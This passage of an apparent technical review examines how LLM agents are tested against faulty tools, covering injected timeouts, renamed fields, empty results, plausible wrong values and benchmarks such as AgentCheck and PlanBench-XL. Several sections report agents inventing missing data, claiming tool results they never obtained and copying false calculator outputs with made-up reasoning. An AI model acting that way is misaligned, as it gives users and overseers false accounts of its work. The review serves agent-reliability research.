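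The wrapper also can't show whether agents wait correctly. It draws a new random number for every call, so a retry has the same chance of success after a millisecond as after a minute. Gupta did see agents fail by abandoning tasks after a rate limit, but their mistake was not retrying at all, rather than retrying too soon.

Probably about 45% of runs had no fault, since tasks took between 2.1 and 5.4 tool calls on average, depending on the setting, and each call had a 17.5% chance of a fault. The pass rates include these runs, which brings the rates for all four conditions closer to the rate without faults. In the main experiment, the pass rate for tasks in their original wording was 96.88%, slightly below the rate with timeouts alone.

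The comparison of agent designs has similar problems. Faults reduced reliability by 7.5% for ReAct, the simpler design, and by 10.0% for Reflexion, which adds a step in which the agent reviews its own failures. Gupta records "successful recoveries" from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) for ReAct and 35 of 52 (67.3%) for Reflexion, which also made more extra calls per fault (1.8 against 1.2). Reviewing a temporary network problem could plausibly lead an agent to change a plan that was fine, but with only about 50 faults for each design, a difference this size could easily be chance.

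### Seven faults and a built-in retry

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, the study used the 165 questions in the validation set. From τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, it used 26 airline tasks with verified answers. The software selects each call for a fault with a probability of 20% and then draws one of seven types:

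| Fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| HTTP 500, an internal server error | 25% |
| HTTP 429, a rate limit | 20% |
| Network failure, such as a refused connection | 15% |
| Incomplete or truncated data | 5% |
| Malformed response | 3% |
| Empty response | 2% |

Most of these faults never reach the model. In the protocol's written description the agent makes the retries, but in the pseudocode the wrapper does. It tries up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, and pauses briefly after each failure. The chance that all three attempts fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so the model receives a fault on only 0.2 × 0.105, or 2.1%, of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it has about a 19% chance of receiving at least one fault, compared with 89% without the built-in retries.

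The faults that do get through are easy to overcome. They are labeled permanent failures in a pseudocode comment, but the wrapper makes a fresh draw for the next call, so a model that repeats the call succeeds 97.9% of the time. The wrapper also returns the error without running the tool, so on τ-bench, where agents issue refunds and change bookings, a blind retry after one of these timeouts cannot issue the same refund twice.

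The fault-robustness score compares accuracy with faults (Acc_fault) to the same model's accuracy without them (Acc₀), and caps the result at 1:

*R*_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

A model that solves 60% of tasks normally and 54% with faults scores 0.90. The score is capped at 1.00 even if the model happens to do better with faults, so it reflects chance drops below the normal result but not chance gains above it.

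Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results site, gives an average over the two benchmarks for each model. The averages range from 0.81 to 1.00, and 12 of the 15 are at least 0.95. Scores for seven of the models, next to their accuracy without faults, show what lies behind the averages:

| Model | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench fault score | GAIA accuracy | GAIA fault score |
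|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 1.00 | 79.2% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.98 | 76.2% | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 1.00 | 52.5% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.78 | 46.7% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 1.00 | 62.8% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 1.00 | 33.2% | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 1.00 | 12.9% | 1.00 |

The Gemini figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. The other τ-bench figures come from the pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The GAIA figures for these three models are inferred from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, by finding the rows that produce each model's overall averages when combined with its τ-bench scores.

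Claude 3 Haiku has a perfect fault score although it solves only about one τ-bench task in five. The score means only that it did no worse with faults than without them. The score is also coarse because the model has so few successes. If each task runs once with faults, one extra failure out of 26 lowers its ratio by almost 0.19.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.78 on τ-bench means about 12 successes with faults, compared with 15 without. The model scored 1.00 on the original set of 50 tasks, which includes these 26, so the lower score may well be noise. GPT-5.2's 0.62 on GAIA is harder to dismiss as noise, because its correct answers fell from 55 to about 34. But GPT-5.2 scored 1.00 on τ-bench, so the drop doesn't suggest a general weakness with broken tools.

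GAIA also had a flaw that could have hidden the effect of faults, since an agent that can look up the answer doesn't need all its tools to work. While auditing the agent software, Princeton found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that some went straight to websites that hosted them. The final results come from software that blocks both routes.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that most models handle technical failures gracefully and that fault robustness has largely reached its ceiling. The scores are high largely because the test is easy. The wrapper clears about nine faults in ten before the model sees them, and one retry clears nearly all the rest. The scores are therefore good evidence that recent models can cope with rare, brief errors, but little evidence of how they handle lasting outages or payments that go through before a timeout.

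### What the agent still has to work out for itself

Rabanser and colleagues use an example to set a more demanding standard for good behaviour. A research agent gets a 503 error from a search service, and then a web page times out. A robust agent pauses and retries the search, switches to another search engine if that fails, and notes in its report that one source was unavailable. A brittle agent gives up, takes the error to mean that there were no results, or invents the missing content. The fault score captures only part of this difference, because GAIA checks the final answer and τ-bench checks the database. An agent that honestly reports that it could not finish the task therefore gets the same score of zero as one that makes something up.

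With loud failures, the agent already knows that a call went wrong, so the tester can concentrate on these choices. For the same reason, such failures are a poor test of whether an agent checks its data. In the protocol's mix, 90% of the faults come with an explicit error, and the other 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty. None is a plausible wrong value. An agent could score 1.00 by retrying after every error, even if it never questioned a result that arrived without one.

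The τ-bench results show how much can go wrong without an error message. Across all the models, the most common rule violation was an incorrect charge or refund, even though most of them had fault scores close to 1.00.

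## Returning malformed, incomplete and empty results

With some faults, the tool reports no error but returns a result that is visibly damaged or contains less than the agent needs. The JSON may stop midway, a list may lack its last entries, a field may have a new name, a price may be in a different unit, or the result may be empty. The agent has to judge whether it can still use the result, and the tester has to decide how much of the answer to leave in it.

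### Moved information and missing information

Suppose the lookup for order 1042 returns the total, 80.00, under `amount_due` instead of `total`, or nested inside a `payment` field. The total is still in the result, and the agent only has to find it. But if the result is cut off after the lamp, it doesn't include the rug's price.

A changed unit is easier for an agent to handle when the field name states the new unit. From `"total_cents": 8000`, the agent can work out that the total is 80.00. But `"total": 8000` is a wrong value with no error signal, and an agent that trusts it would refund 100 times the correct amount.

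Models solve many more tasks when information in tool results is rearranged or renamed than when it is missing. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave seven models short tasks with 16 simulated tools. The models solved 97.9% of tasks on average when the tools worked, 46.0% when the test renamed, reordered or nested the output fields, and 14.2% when it dropped fields or cut off supporting data. To pass, a model had to give the original correct result, so it failed even if it accurately reported that data was missing.

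The 14.2% is therefore weak evidence about the models unless the answer was still recoverable. An annotator judged 60 of the results with missing data and found the answer at least partly recoverable in all 20 mild cases, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 severe ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that impossible tasks don't explain the failures. This is convincing for the mild cases but not for the severe ones, where all seven models together solved only 1 task in 48. The annotator also counted partial recovery, for which the models got no credit.

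A shortened list can be harder to spot than broken JSON because it may still be valid JSON. If a customer has 12 orders and the tool returns 10 in a properly closed list, nothing in the text shows that two are missing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) analyses the extreme case, a lookup that returns only the first match. The result looks the same whether one or two records match, so the agent can't tell whether to go ahead or ask the user which one they meant. A total count beside the records resolves this, so a tester who wants the agent to be able to notice the missing orders can leave `"count": 12` next to the 10 entries.

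Real tools also return incomplete results. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools such as the genetic database ClinVar, found that failures most often affected completeness, with 28 occurrences.

### Renamed inputs and renamed outputs

Schema drift tests different skills depending on whether the tester renames an input or an output field. A renamed input makes the agent's usual call fail, as in Kraishan's experiments, and the agent has to correct the name and call again. If the tester renames an output field, the call succeeds, and the agent has to work out what the new name means and gets no error if it is wrong. For example, `amount_due` could be the order total or what the customer still owes, which is 0.00 for a paid order.

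This difference may explain why agents handled schema drift well in one test and poorly in another. Mazumder and Lia's five agents passed all 50 schema-drift runs, whereas the models in ToolRobustBench solved fewer than half of the tasks with renamed or nested outputs. Mazumder and Lia's example is `query` shortened to `q`, which looks like an input. Their agents also only had to detect the mismatch, while the ToolRobustBench models had to extract the right answer.

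Agents also get parameter names wrong without any injected fault. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The prompt described the tools but left out their parameter names, so agents guessed them, such as `duration` where the tool expected `duration_minutes`. When Gurram added the names, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. A tester who leaves out parameter names may mistake a poor prompt for a weakness in handling faults.

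### When an empty result is true

An empty result, such as the empty list for order 1042, is ambiguous. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business agents, gives the example of an agent that diagnoses "no outage" because it cannot reach the monitoring data. The method labels each piece of evidence as found, searched for but not found, not retrieved because the lookup failed, or out of date. Even a successful search with no match proves absence only if the source is complete. For example, a database of this year's orders can't show that a customer has never bought anything.

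Some tools can't make this distinction for the agent. An order database can report that it is offline, but a search engine can't detect that it missed the relevant page, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out.

How far an agent should trust an empty result depends on what it knew beforehand. Suppose a search misses an existing order 2% of the time and never invents one. If *p* is the probability that the order exists before the search, the probability that it exists after an empty result is

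0.02*p* / (0.02*p* + 1 − *p*)

For an email address picked at random, *p* might be 0.10 and the result about 0.2%, so the agent can reasonably accept the empty list. For the customer who has just sent back a lamp and a rug, *p* might be 0.99 and the result about 66%, so the agent should search again.

A test of empty results needs a matching case in which the empty result is true. Suppose a customer asks whether any other orders are on the way. In the version with a fault, a desk is on its way, but the test replaces the tool's result with `[]`. In the matching version, there is no other order, and the tool correctly returns `[]`. If the tester ran only the version with the fault, an agent that treats every empty list as a failed lookup would get a perfect score, although it could never tell a customer that nothing else is coming. That agent would fail the matching version, while an agent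 that always answers "none" would pass it and fail the version with the fault.

The model reads the same text in both versions, so it needs another way to tell them apart, such as a search of shipments by address. Without one, the most accurate answer in both cases is that the search found no other orders.

### ToolBench-X

*Beyond Function Calling* presents *ToolBench-X*, a benchmark that covers many of these faults in 1,106 tasks. One task is to add up the calories in several meals, and another is to find a discount code that works at several shops. Most tasks use four tools, and each task has one of five types of fault, called hazards. Every task remains solvable. To confirm this, a program ran the expected recovery route for each candidate task, and human reviewers checked it.

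| Hazard | What goes wrong | How the agent can recover | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The value arrives in a new form, such as inside another field or with a unit attached | Extract the value and convert it to the required form | 58.1% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its description | Work out how the new behaviour relates to the old | 42.3% |
| Execution failure | The tool receives a valid call but times out or crashes | Retry a few times or use another tool | 32.6% |
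| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or inconsistent data | Check that each source is complete and resolve the differences | 31.9% |
| Invocation error | The call does not reach the tool as intended, for instance because an argument is lost on the way | Check the inputs and rebuild the call | 26.0% |

The averages cover twelve models. The best, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of all tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%, and the weakest, Kimi-K2.6, solved 21.2%. As in ToolRobustBench, the models did fairly well when the result contained the right value in an unfamiliar form.

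*Beyond Function Calling* concludes from the low score for invocation errors that models are worse at writing correct calls than at interpreting results. But the benchmark defines an invocation error as a call that gets lost or altered on its way to the tool, so the low score may also mean that agents fail to notice that the tool has answered a different request. The five hazards also appear in different tasks, without separate clean scores for each group of tasks, so some of the differences in score may come from the tasks themselves.

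After the first failed result, agents called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, but the models that retried most were not consistently more accurate. In 48.6% of the failed runs, the agent kept calling tools without recovering, and in 26.7% it gave up early or returned an invalid answer.

### Naming the fault after a failed attempt

An agent might fail because it doesn't recognise the fault or because it runs out of attempts. To separate these explanations, *Beyond Function Calling* compares four conditions on 200 of the tasks, with five models:

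| Condition | What the agent gets | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One attempt with faulty tools | – |
| Extra rounds | Ten more rounds after a failed attempt, with no explanation | +3.5 to +11.5 points |
| Hint | After a failed attempt, a short description of what is wrong with the tools | +25.5 to +35.5 points |
| Clean tools | The same tasks without faults | roughly +35 to +50 points |

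GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 84.0% with hints and 52.0% with extra rounds. The hints recovered roughly 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to the faults. Extra rounds alone helped much less, which suggests that agents struggle mainly with diagnosing a fault and can often deal with it once they know what it is.

The prompts complicate this conclusion. They told agents to retry a failed tool at most once "without recovery hints" and to reuse values exactly unless a hint called for converting them. An agent that correctly diagnosed a changed format on its own was therefore still under instructions not to convert the value. Because a hint could lift such a restriction as well as identify the fault, some of the gain may come from lifting the restriction.

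The hint also uses information that a company running a deployed agent, such as a refund agent, usually lacks. The tester has the correct answer, so they can tell that the first attempt failed, and they know which fault the layer injected. The experiment helps explain why agents fail, but the hint is not a ready-made fix.

A correct diagnosis also doesn't always change what an agent does. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents answered questions using a search tool that had stopped returning relevant text. They recognised that the results were useless but usually kept searching. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them by itself. When the experimenters forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

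### Reporting a fault and finishing the task

Whether an agent "handles" missing data depends on what the test rewards. AgentCheck gives credit for an honest report even if the agent never finishes the task. It has ten scenarios for each of twelve fault types, and four of those types are attacks. For the other eight, Mazumder and Lia give these criteria and results:

| Fault | The agent passes if it… | Average passes out of 10 |
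|---|---|---|
| Timeout | acknowledges it and invents nothing | 8.6 |
| Server error | reports it and invents no value | 9.4 |
| Permission denied | reports the refusal and does not work around it | 8.8 |
| Schema drift | detects the mismatch | 10.0 |
| Outdated data | warns that the data may be old | 5.0 |
| Contradiction between tools | acknowledges the conflict instead of picking one value | 5.2 |
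| Answer to a different question | detects that the topic is wrong | 4.6 |
| Empty result without an error | treats it as missing data, not as a negative finding | 4.2 |

The averages cover five agents built on four models. Empty results were the hardest fault overall, but the agents differed widely. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent passed 9 of the 10 empty-result scenarios, the two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents passed 5 each, and the Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 mini agents passed 1 each. Small differences mean little because scores vary between runs. When Mazumder and Lia ran the Llama agent a second time, its passes fell from 5 to 3 in the permission scenarios and rose from 1 to 3 in the scenarios where the tool result answered a different question.

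*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite pattern. The study tested 24 models with five kinds of tool disturbance: failed calls, incomplete results, wrong facts, misleading content and irrelevant extra text. A language model generated the disturbances using a prompt tuned to make OpenAI's o3 fail as often as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. Failed calls lowered the average score the most, to 0.31, while incomplete results were among the less harmful disturbances.

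The difference in scoring can explain much of this. AgentNoiseBench requires the agent to complete the task, whereas AgentCheck passes an agent that reports an error and stops. A failed call is easy to notice but can block the task. An empty list is easy to misread, and an incomplete result may still contain enough to finish the task. A tester who cares about both task completion and honest reporting should record them separately.

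Wang and colleagues also conclude that agents are much more sensitive to faulty tools than to confusing users. This is true on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, where average success fell from 64% to 42% with tool faults and to 56% with confusing users. But the two had almost the same effect on VitaBench, a second set of interactive service tasks, where average success fell from 41% to 32% with tool faults and to 33% with confusing users.

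### Inventing the missing data

An agent that lacks a result may make one up. In one AgentCheck run, the layer made a tool that checks whether a computer job's schedule is valid time out. The Llama agent never received an answer, but it told the user that the schedule was valid and had been created. *AgentAbstain* (2026) scores a made-up result as a failure but accepts a partial answer that clearly marks what the agent could not verify.

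*Fabrication After Tool Failure* measured how this behaviour varies with the type of fault. Its 1,024 test items ask for an exact value, such as a bank balance or a blood-test result, that only a tool can supply. The tool always returns something unusable, however often the agent retries. The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt telling it to base its answer on the returned value. It counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding one:

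| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| A redaction mark in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| A result without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| A server error or timeout | 0.0% |

The model did worst when something occupied the place where the answer should have been. An obvious gap was safer.

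These rates don't show how often the model invented a value, because they include answers that repeat the damaged one. A reply that gives a customer's balance as "#Zx!!" counts the same as one that gives a made-up $4,182.30, even though the customer can see that something is wrong with the first. The test also has no matching cases with usable or truly empty results, so a model that reported a failed lookup every time would get a perfect score.

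*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) found far more fabrication after silent failures than *Fabrication After Tool Failure* did. When 12 simulated tools returned empty, null or malformed data without an error, 56.6% of valid responses from four models contained fabricated results. The two papers used different models, tools and prompts, so there is no single rate that testers should expect.

Agents can also act without the information they need. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes APIFault, a test that breaks a lookup the agent needs before changing a record, then checks whether the agent got the information another way before making the change. In airline tasks, some agents that tried to recover completed the task but made changes that nothing they had read supported. For example, a refund agent might guess 80.00 after a failed lookup, and a test that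 checks only the final balance would count the guess as a success if it was correct.

Agents can invent results even when no tool has failed. In Gurram's experiments, agents reported results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was the software around the models. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, the software accepted the answer and never ran the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which the nine proprietary models ran no tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software, but in 93.5% when it used its native tool-calling format.

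An agent that rarely runs tools can look immune to faults. When Gurram injected a wrong argument into the first tool call, Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate rose only from 94.9% to 95.4%. The model had run no tool in 165 of the 175 runs, so there was rarely a call to corrupt.

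## Returning plausible but wrong values

If a tool returns a total of 48.00 for order 1042 instead of 80.00, the agent gets no error message or broken text that would reveal the mistake. It can catch the mistake only by checking the value against something else. The difficulty depends on how the tester made the value, because some false values contradict common sense and others contradict nothing the agent has seen.

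### From impossible to believable values

A tester can falsify a result in at least six ways. The table sorts them roughly by how easy they are to detect. Its examples reuse the earlier order for a lamp at 50.00 and a rug at 30.00, with a total of 80.00.

| What the tester does | Example | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Returns something impossible | The refund status is "tuna" | Common sense |
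| Returns a value from another field | The refund status is "delivered", which is the order's status | The meaning of the field |
| Drops a list item | Only the lamp is listed, but the total is still 80.00 | The prices no longer add up to the total |
| Shifts a number | The total is 48.00 | The item prices, if the result includes them, or the payment record |
| Returns stale data | The order as it stood before the customer added the rug, with a total of 50.00 | A date, or a source with newer data |
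| Has a language model write a false result | A note explains that a voucher for 32.00 reduced the total to 48.00 | An independent source |

An impossible value tests whether the agent checks a tool's result before passing it on. "Tuna", the example from *PlanBench-XL*, is one such value, and a negative stock count would be another. The agent can reject either one without consulting a second source. An agent that rejects "tuna" might still accept a plausible wrong value such as 48.00.

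A tester can return a value from the wrong field to see whether the agent checks the result against what it asked for. "Delivered" looks odd as a refund status, but if the tester swaps the billing and shipping addresses, both still look normal.

To notice that the layer has dropped an item or changed a number, the agent has to compare one part of the result with another. The tester decides how much inconsistency to leave. If the layer removes the rug but leaves the total at 80.00, the agent can see that the remaining prices don't add up to the total. If the layer also lowers the total to 50.00, the result is internally consistent. The change must also be large enough to matter. Sun and colleagues treat a tool's error as critical only if it makes the outcome of the task worse, and changing the total to 80.01 is unlikely to do that.

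Stale data is harder to catch because it was once true, so its parts usually agree. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) creates it by showing the agent information from an earlier state while leaving the environment unchanged. The layer therefore has to save earlier results, and the tester has to check that something relevant has changed since. The study distinguishes two ways to recover, refreshing (querying the environment again) and replanning (reconsidering the next steps using what the agent already has). Replanning can't help if nothing in the conversation contradicts the old total. A refresh can, unless the layer imitates an outdated cache and returns the old total every time, in which case the agent needs another source.

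A language model can write a false result that explains away its own inconsistencies, as the voucher note does. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) suggests how effective this can be. In that study, several models worked together over multiple rounds to write and refine misleading evidence. The seven models tested resisted blunt false statements, but the refined evidence raised their belief scores for false claims by an average of 93.0%. The evidence was not presented as the result of a tool call, so the figure may not apply to agents.

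False results written by a model also need more checking than shifted numbers. The model may change facts that the tester wanted to keep, or write a text that still supports the correct answer, so it is safest to write and check the texts before the test. A tool that takes actions can instead return a false confirmation, such as one for a refund that was never issued.

### A broken calculator

Sun and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. Its models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The researchers generated 300 equations with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). Each prompt contained an equation and a calculator's result, so the models did not call the calculator themselves. They could either accept the result or work out the answer on their own. In the broken condition, the researchers changed the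 result by replacing a digit, shifting the magnitude or flipping the sign, so a correct answer of 25 might become 21, 205 or −25.

| Model | No calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator | Broken calculator with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 99% | 23% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 98% | 76% | 82% |
| Command-R | 63% | 86% | 16% | 14% |
| Command-R+ | 77% | 94% | 57% | 76% |
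| Gemini 1.5 | 90% | 98% | 84% | 90% |

The percentages are the share of equations each model solved, and the first column gives each model's best result from three prompts. GPT-3.5 solved 85% of the equations alone but only 23% when given the broken calculator. The models often copied the false number and made up reasoning to support it. Sun and colleagues call this overtrust, but the prompt told the models to refer to the calculator's output, so in some cases they may have been following that instruction.

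The disclaimer told the model that the tool could sometimes be wrong and asked it to verify the output. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 30 points and Command-R+'s by about 19, but did not improve Command-R's. It worked better when the models reasoned step by step, in which case GPT-3.5 reached 81% with the disclaimer, compared with 46% without it. The experiment didn't test the warning and the instruction to verify separately, so we can't tell which of them helped.

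Sun and colleagues also gave the models the easier task of accepting or rejecting the calculator's result without solving the equation. They mixed the 300 false results with 300 correct ones, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 79%, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 both scored 92%. To score 79%, GPT-3.5 must have rejected at least 58% of the false results, even if it accepted every correct one. Yet it solved only 23% of the equations when it was given the same false results and had to produce an answer. Testing whether a model can judge a result as correct or incorrect may therefore overestimate how often an agent will question a result in the middle of a task.

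With the direct question, warnings made the smaller models reject too many results, including correct ones. When models reasoned step by step, most of their errors also came from rejecting correct results, because they copied the equation incorrectly and the result did not match their version.

The size of an error was a poor predictor of whether a model rejected it, and the number of changed characters mattered more. For example, changing 123 to 119 alters two characters but shifts the value by only 4, while changing it to −123 adds one character and shifts the value by 246. However, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 spotted flipped signs most easily, so the character count doesn't fully explain the rejections. All five models rejected far fewer false results when the correct answer was above a million. Testers who vary only the percentage by which they shift a number may therefore miss part of what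 makes an error noticeable.

### Errors in a robot's tools

In their second experiment, Sun and colleagues used mistakes that the tools made on their own instead of injecting errors. The tools were part of a system that controls a simulated household robot in ALFRED, a benchmark of tasks such as putting a cooked apple in the sink. An action planner proposes the robot's next move, and may propose picking up a pillow that is out of reach. An object detector lists what the camera sees, and may mistake a tomato for an apple. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw the camera image, the robot's task and one tool's output, and had to accept or reject the output.

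Without extra help, the models had F1 scores between 43 and 68 out of 100. F1 falls both when a model misses cases and when it flags the wrong ones. The disclaimer that had helped with the calculator made little difference here. GPT-4o's score on the planner went from 43 to 42, and neither model improved on the detector. A checklist of typical planner mistakes helped Gemini more, raising its score from 49 to 63. For a problem like this, telling a model how a tool fails may be more useful than warning it that the tool can fail.

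The models also rejected many detector outputs that were good enough. They had trouble telling which mistakes affected the task. For example, if the robot has to fetch an apple, it doesn't matter that the detector missed the bread. An agent that makes this error would waste calls checking details it doesn't need. The samples were small, with 490 planner outputs and 214 detector outputs.

### When trusting a tool is reasonable

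Copying a calculator is normally sensible, and the scores above can be used to work out when it stops being so. Suppose the calculator is right in a fraction *q* of cases. GPT-3.5's expected accuracy with it is then

98.7*q* + 22.7(1 − *q*)

If *q* is above about 0.82, this exceeds the 85.3% that GPT-3.5 solved without a calculator. For Gemini 1.5, which copied false results less often, the threshold is about 0.45. A real calculator is almost always right, so it would have helped all five models, including those that did worst in the experiment. A test with only false results measures how much an agent loses by trusting wrong results. The tester also needs correct results to measure how much the agent would lose by trusting the tool less.

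*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from its own experiments. A model's tendency to revise its answer can help when it was unsure but mislead it when it was right. Most of the harm occurs when the model had better reasons for its own answer than the tool could be expected to provide.

*ToolGate* (2026) measured how often wrong tool outputs led agents to abandon correct answers to questions about images. The experimenters made the agent commit to an answer just before and just after a tool call. When the first answer was right and the tool was wrong, the second answer was wrong in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. The tools made these errors without any intervention, and the experimenters used another model to label the wrong outputs. In a separate test, a tool falsely reported that an object in the picture was absent. The agent largely stopped believing that the object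 was there, and a prompt encouraging scepticism only partly restored its belief.

In fault-injection tests, it also makes sense to ask the agent for an answer before the tool call, because this shows whether the false value replaced a correct belief. Often, though, the agent has no belief about the value before the call. The refund agent, for example, can't know what order 1042 cost until it looks it up, so it has no answer of its own to compare with 48.00.

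### PlanBench-XL

In the 327 tasks of *PlanBench-XL*, agents have to find details in an online shop's records, and each task takes at least five tool calls. The records are invented, so agents can't know the answers from training and have to rely on tools. In one task, the agent starts with the number of a delivery attempt and has to find the account that paid for the order by going through the shipment, the order, a return request and a refund. The agent also has to search for the tools it needs, because it doesn't see all 1,665 at once.

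The benchmark injects faults by replacing some tools on a correct route when they come up in the agent's search. A replacement may return an error, return an impossible value without an error, or do a different but related job. The first two kinds have names and descriptions similar to the original's, so the agent discovers the problem only by calling them. The third kind has a description that reveals its real function. At least one correct route always remains open.

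The faults made hard tasks much harder. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks without them, about 30% when the benchmark blocked nearly all routes with a mixture of the three kinds of fault, and 11.4% when only the longest route remained. When the benchmark used one kind at a time, silent failures gave the lowest accuracy for all four models compared (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B). The benchmark blocked the same tools each time, so the difference comes from what the replacements did.

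A second measure, the *untrusted input rejection rate*, is the share of attempted tool calls that the benchmark's software blocks because an input came from an unreliable tool. A higher rate is worse, because it means the agent tried to use such inputs more often. The rate averaged 11.99% with silent failures, 9.89% with misleading tools and 9.67% with explicit errors.

*PlanBench-XL* takes the difference as a sign that agents reuse values from silent failures more often. They probably do, but a gap of 2.3 points is weak evidence, and the published confidence intervals cover only the runs without injected faults. Every version of the benchmark, including the one without injected faults, also contains 925 unreliable tools, which return outdated values, values from the wrong field or estimates, or don't work at all. Agents can read about these flaws in the tools' descriptions. Agents that used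 these tools' values added to the rate in all three conditions. The tools presumably account for most of the 9.67% with explicit errors, since an agent would not normally pass on an error message as an order number. Without injected faults, the same four models averaged only 1.8%. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from agents losing good tools and turning to unreliable ones, whichever kind of failure affected the good tools.

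The contrast is clearer in what the agents did after calling a replacement tool. They used the returned value in a later call after 42.2% of silent failures and after none of the explicit ones. The rate for silent failures was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama. The comparison is slightly uneven because only a silent failure provides a value to reuse. But 42.2% is high given that the values were supposed to be impossible, which is the easiest kind of wrong value to catch.

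Two of the published runs show examples of these values. In one, GPT-5.4 needed an account reference. The first tool reported that its service was unavailable, and a similar tool returned "aaabbbundefined". GPT-5.4 gave that as its final answer instead of the correct "acct_tok_4242". In the other run, Gemini 3.5 Flash asked for a payment identifier and got −2147483648, the lowest number a 32-bit integer can hold and a typical result of a software bug. It called a different tool and got a valid identifier. It then called an unreliable tool with "Preview" in its name and submitted the result, "acct_tok_5212". *PlanBench-XL* presents this run as an example of accepting a silent failure, but in the steps it lists, the agent tried another tool after getting the absurd value and accepted a wrong value only when it was believable.

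The instructions may have encouraged such mistakes by requiring the answer to come from a successful tool call without warning agents that such a call could return a false value. A lack of options or time doesn't explain most of the failures. In 71.1% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs with blocked tools, the agent had already found a tool that would have brought it closer to the answer. Telling agents to continue after a wrong answer raised accuracy by less than five points for most models.

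The models also failed in different ways. When tools were blocked, GPT-5.4 ended 80.6% of its failed runs with a statement that it couldn't find the answer, while Llama ended 71.7% of its failed runs with a wrong value.

### One false result, then honest tools

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies a single error in an otherwise reliable system using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The experimenters took runs in which an agent had answered correctly, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue from there with tools that worked normally.

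This design improves on random faults because every agent encounters the false result, and that result is known to matter. Starting from successful runs also removes questions the agent could not answer anyway, but the recovery rates then apply only to questions it had already answered correctly. An agent may occasionally fail even when nothing is altered, so the best baseline is a second set of runs that restart at the same point with the true result.

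The study covers 3,175 altered runs across three models and six types of corruption. The agents answered correctly in 87.5% of the judged runs. In about 63% of those correct runs, or 54.8% of all judged runs, they did not acknowledge that the earlier evidence was wrong.

The agents often detected that evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually did not detect evidence that was fluent and wrong. The table at the start of this section's examples follows the same order, from conspicuous to believable.

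Recovery depended most on the model. Across conditions, GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%. If those ranges cover the different types of corruption, the large differences in what the agents noticed barely show in their final answers.

Differences in setup may explain why the recovery rate was high in the HotpotQA runs while results in *PlanBench-XL* were poor. In the HotpotQA runs, one result was false and all later results were unaltered, so an agent could find the truth just by continuing to search. Wikipedia also repeats many facts in several articles, and a model may remember some of them from training. In *PlanBench-XL*, the replacement tools stayed broken, few correct routes remained, and the answers came from invented records that no model could remember.

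### How a correct answer can hide a missed error

An agent can miss a false value and still finish the task correctly. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) gives three reasons a correct outcome can hide faulty reasoning: chance, redundancy and later correction. All three can occur with the refund agent after its lookup returns 48.00 instead of 80.00.

Suppose the agent has read a figure of 48.00 and then opens the payment record to find out which card to refund. The record shows a payment of 80.00, and the agent refunds that amount because it is the last figure it has read. This is redundancy, because the agent never compared the two figures and might have refunded 48.00 if it had read them in the opposite order.

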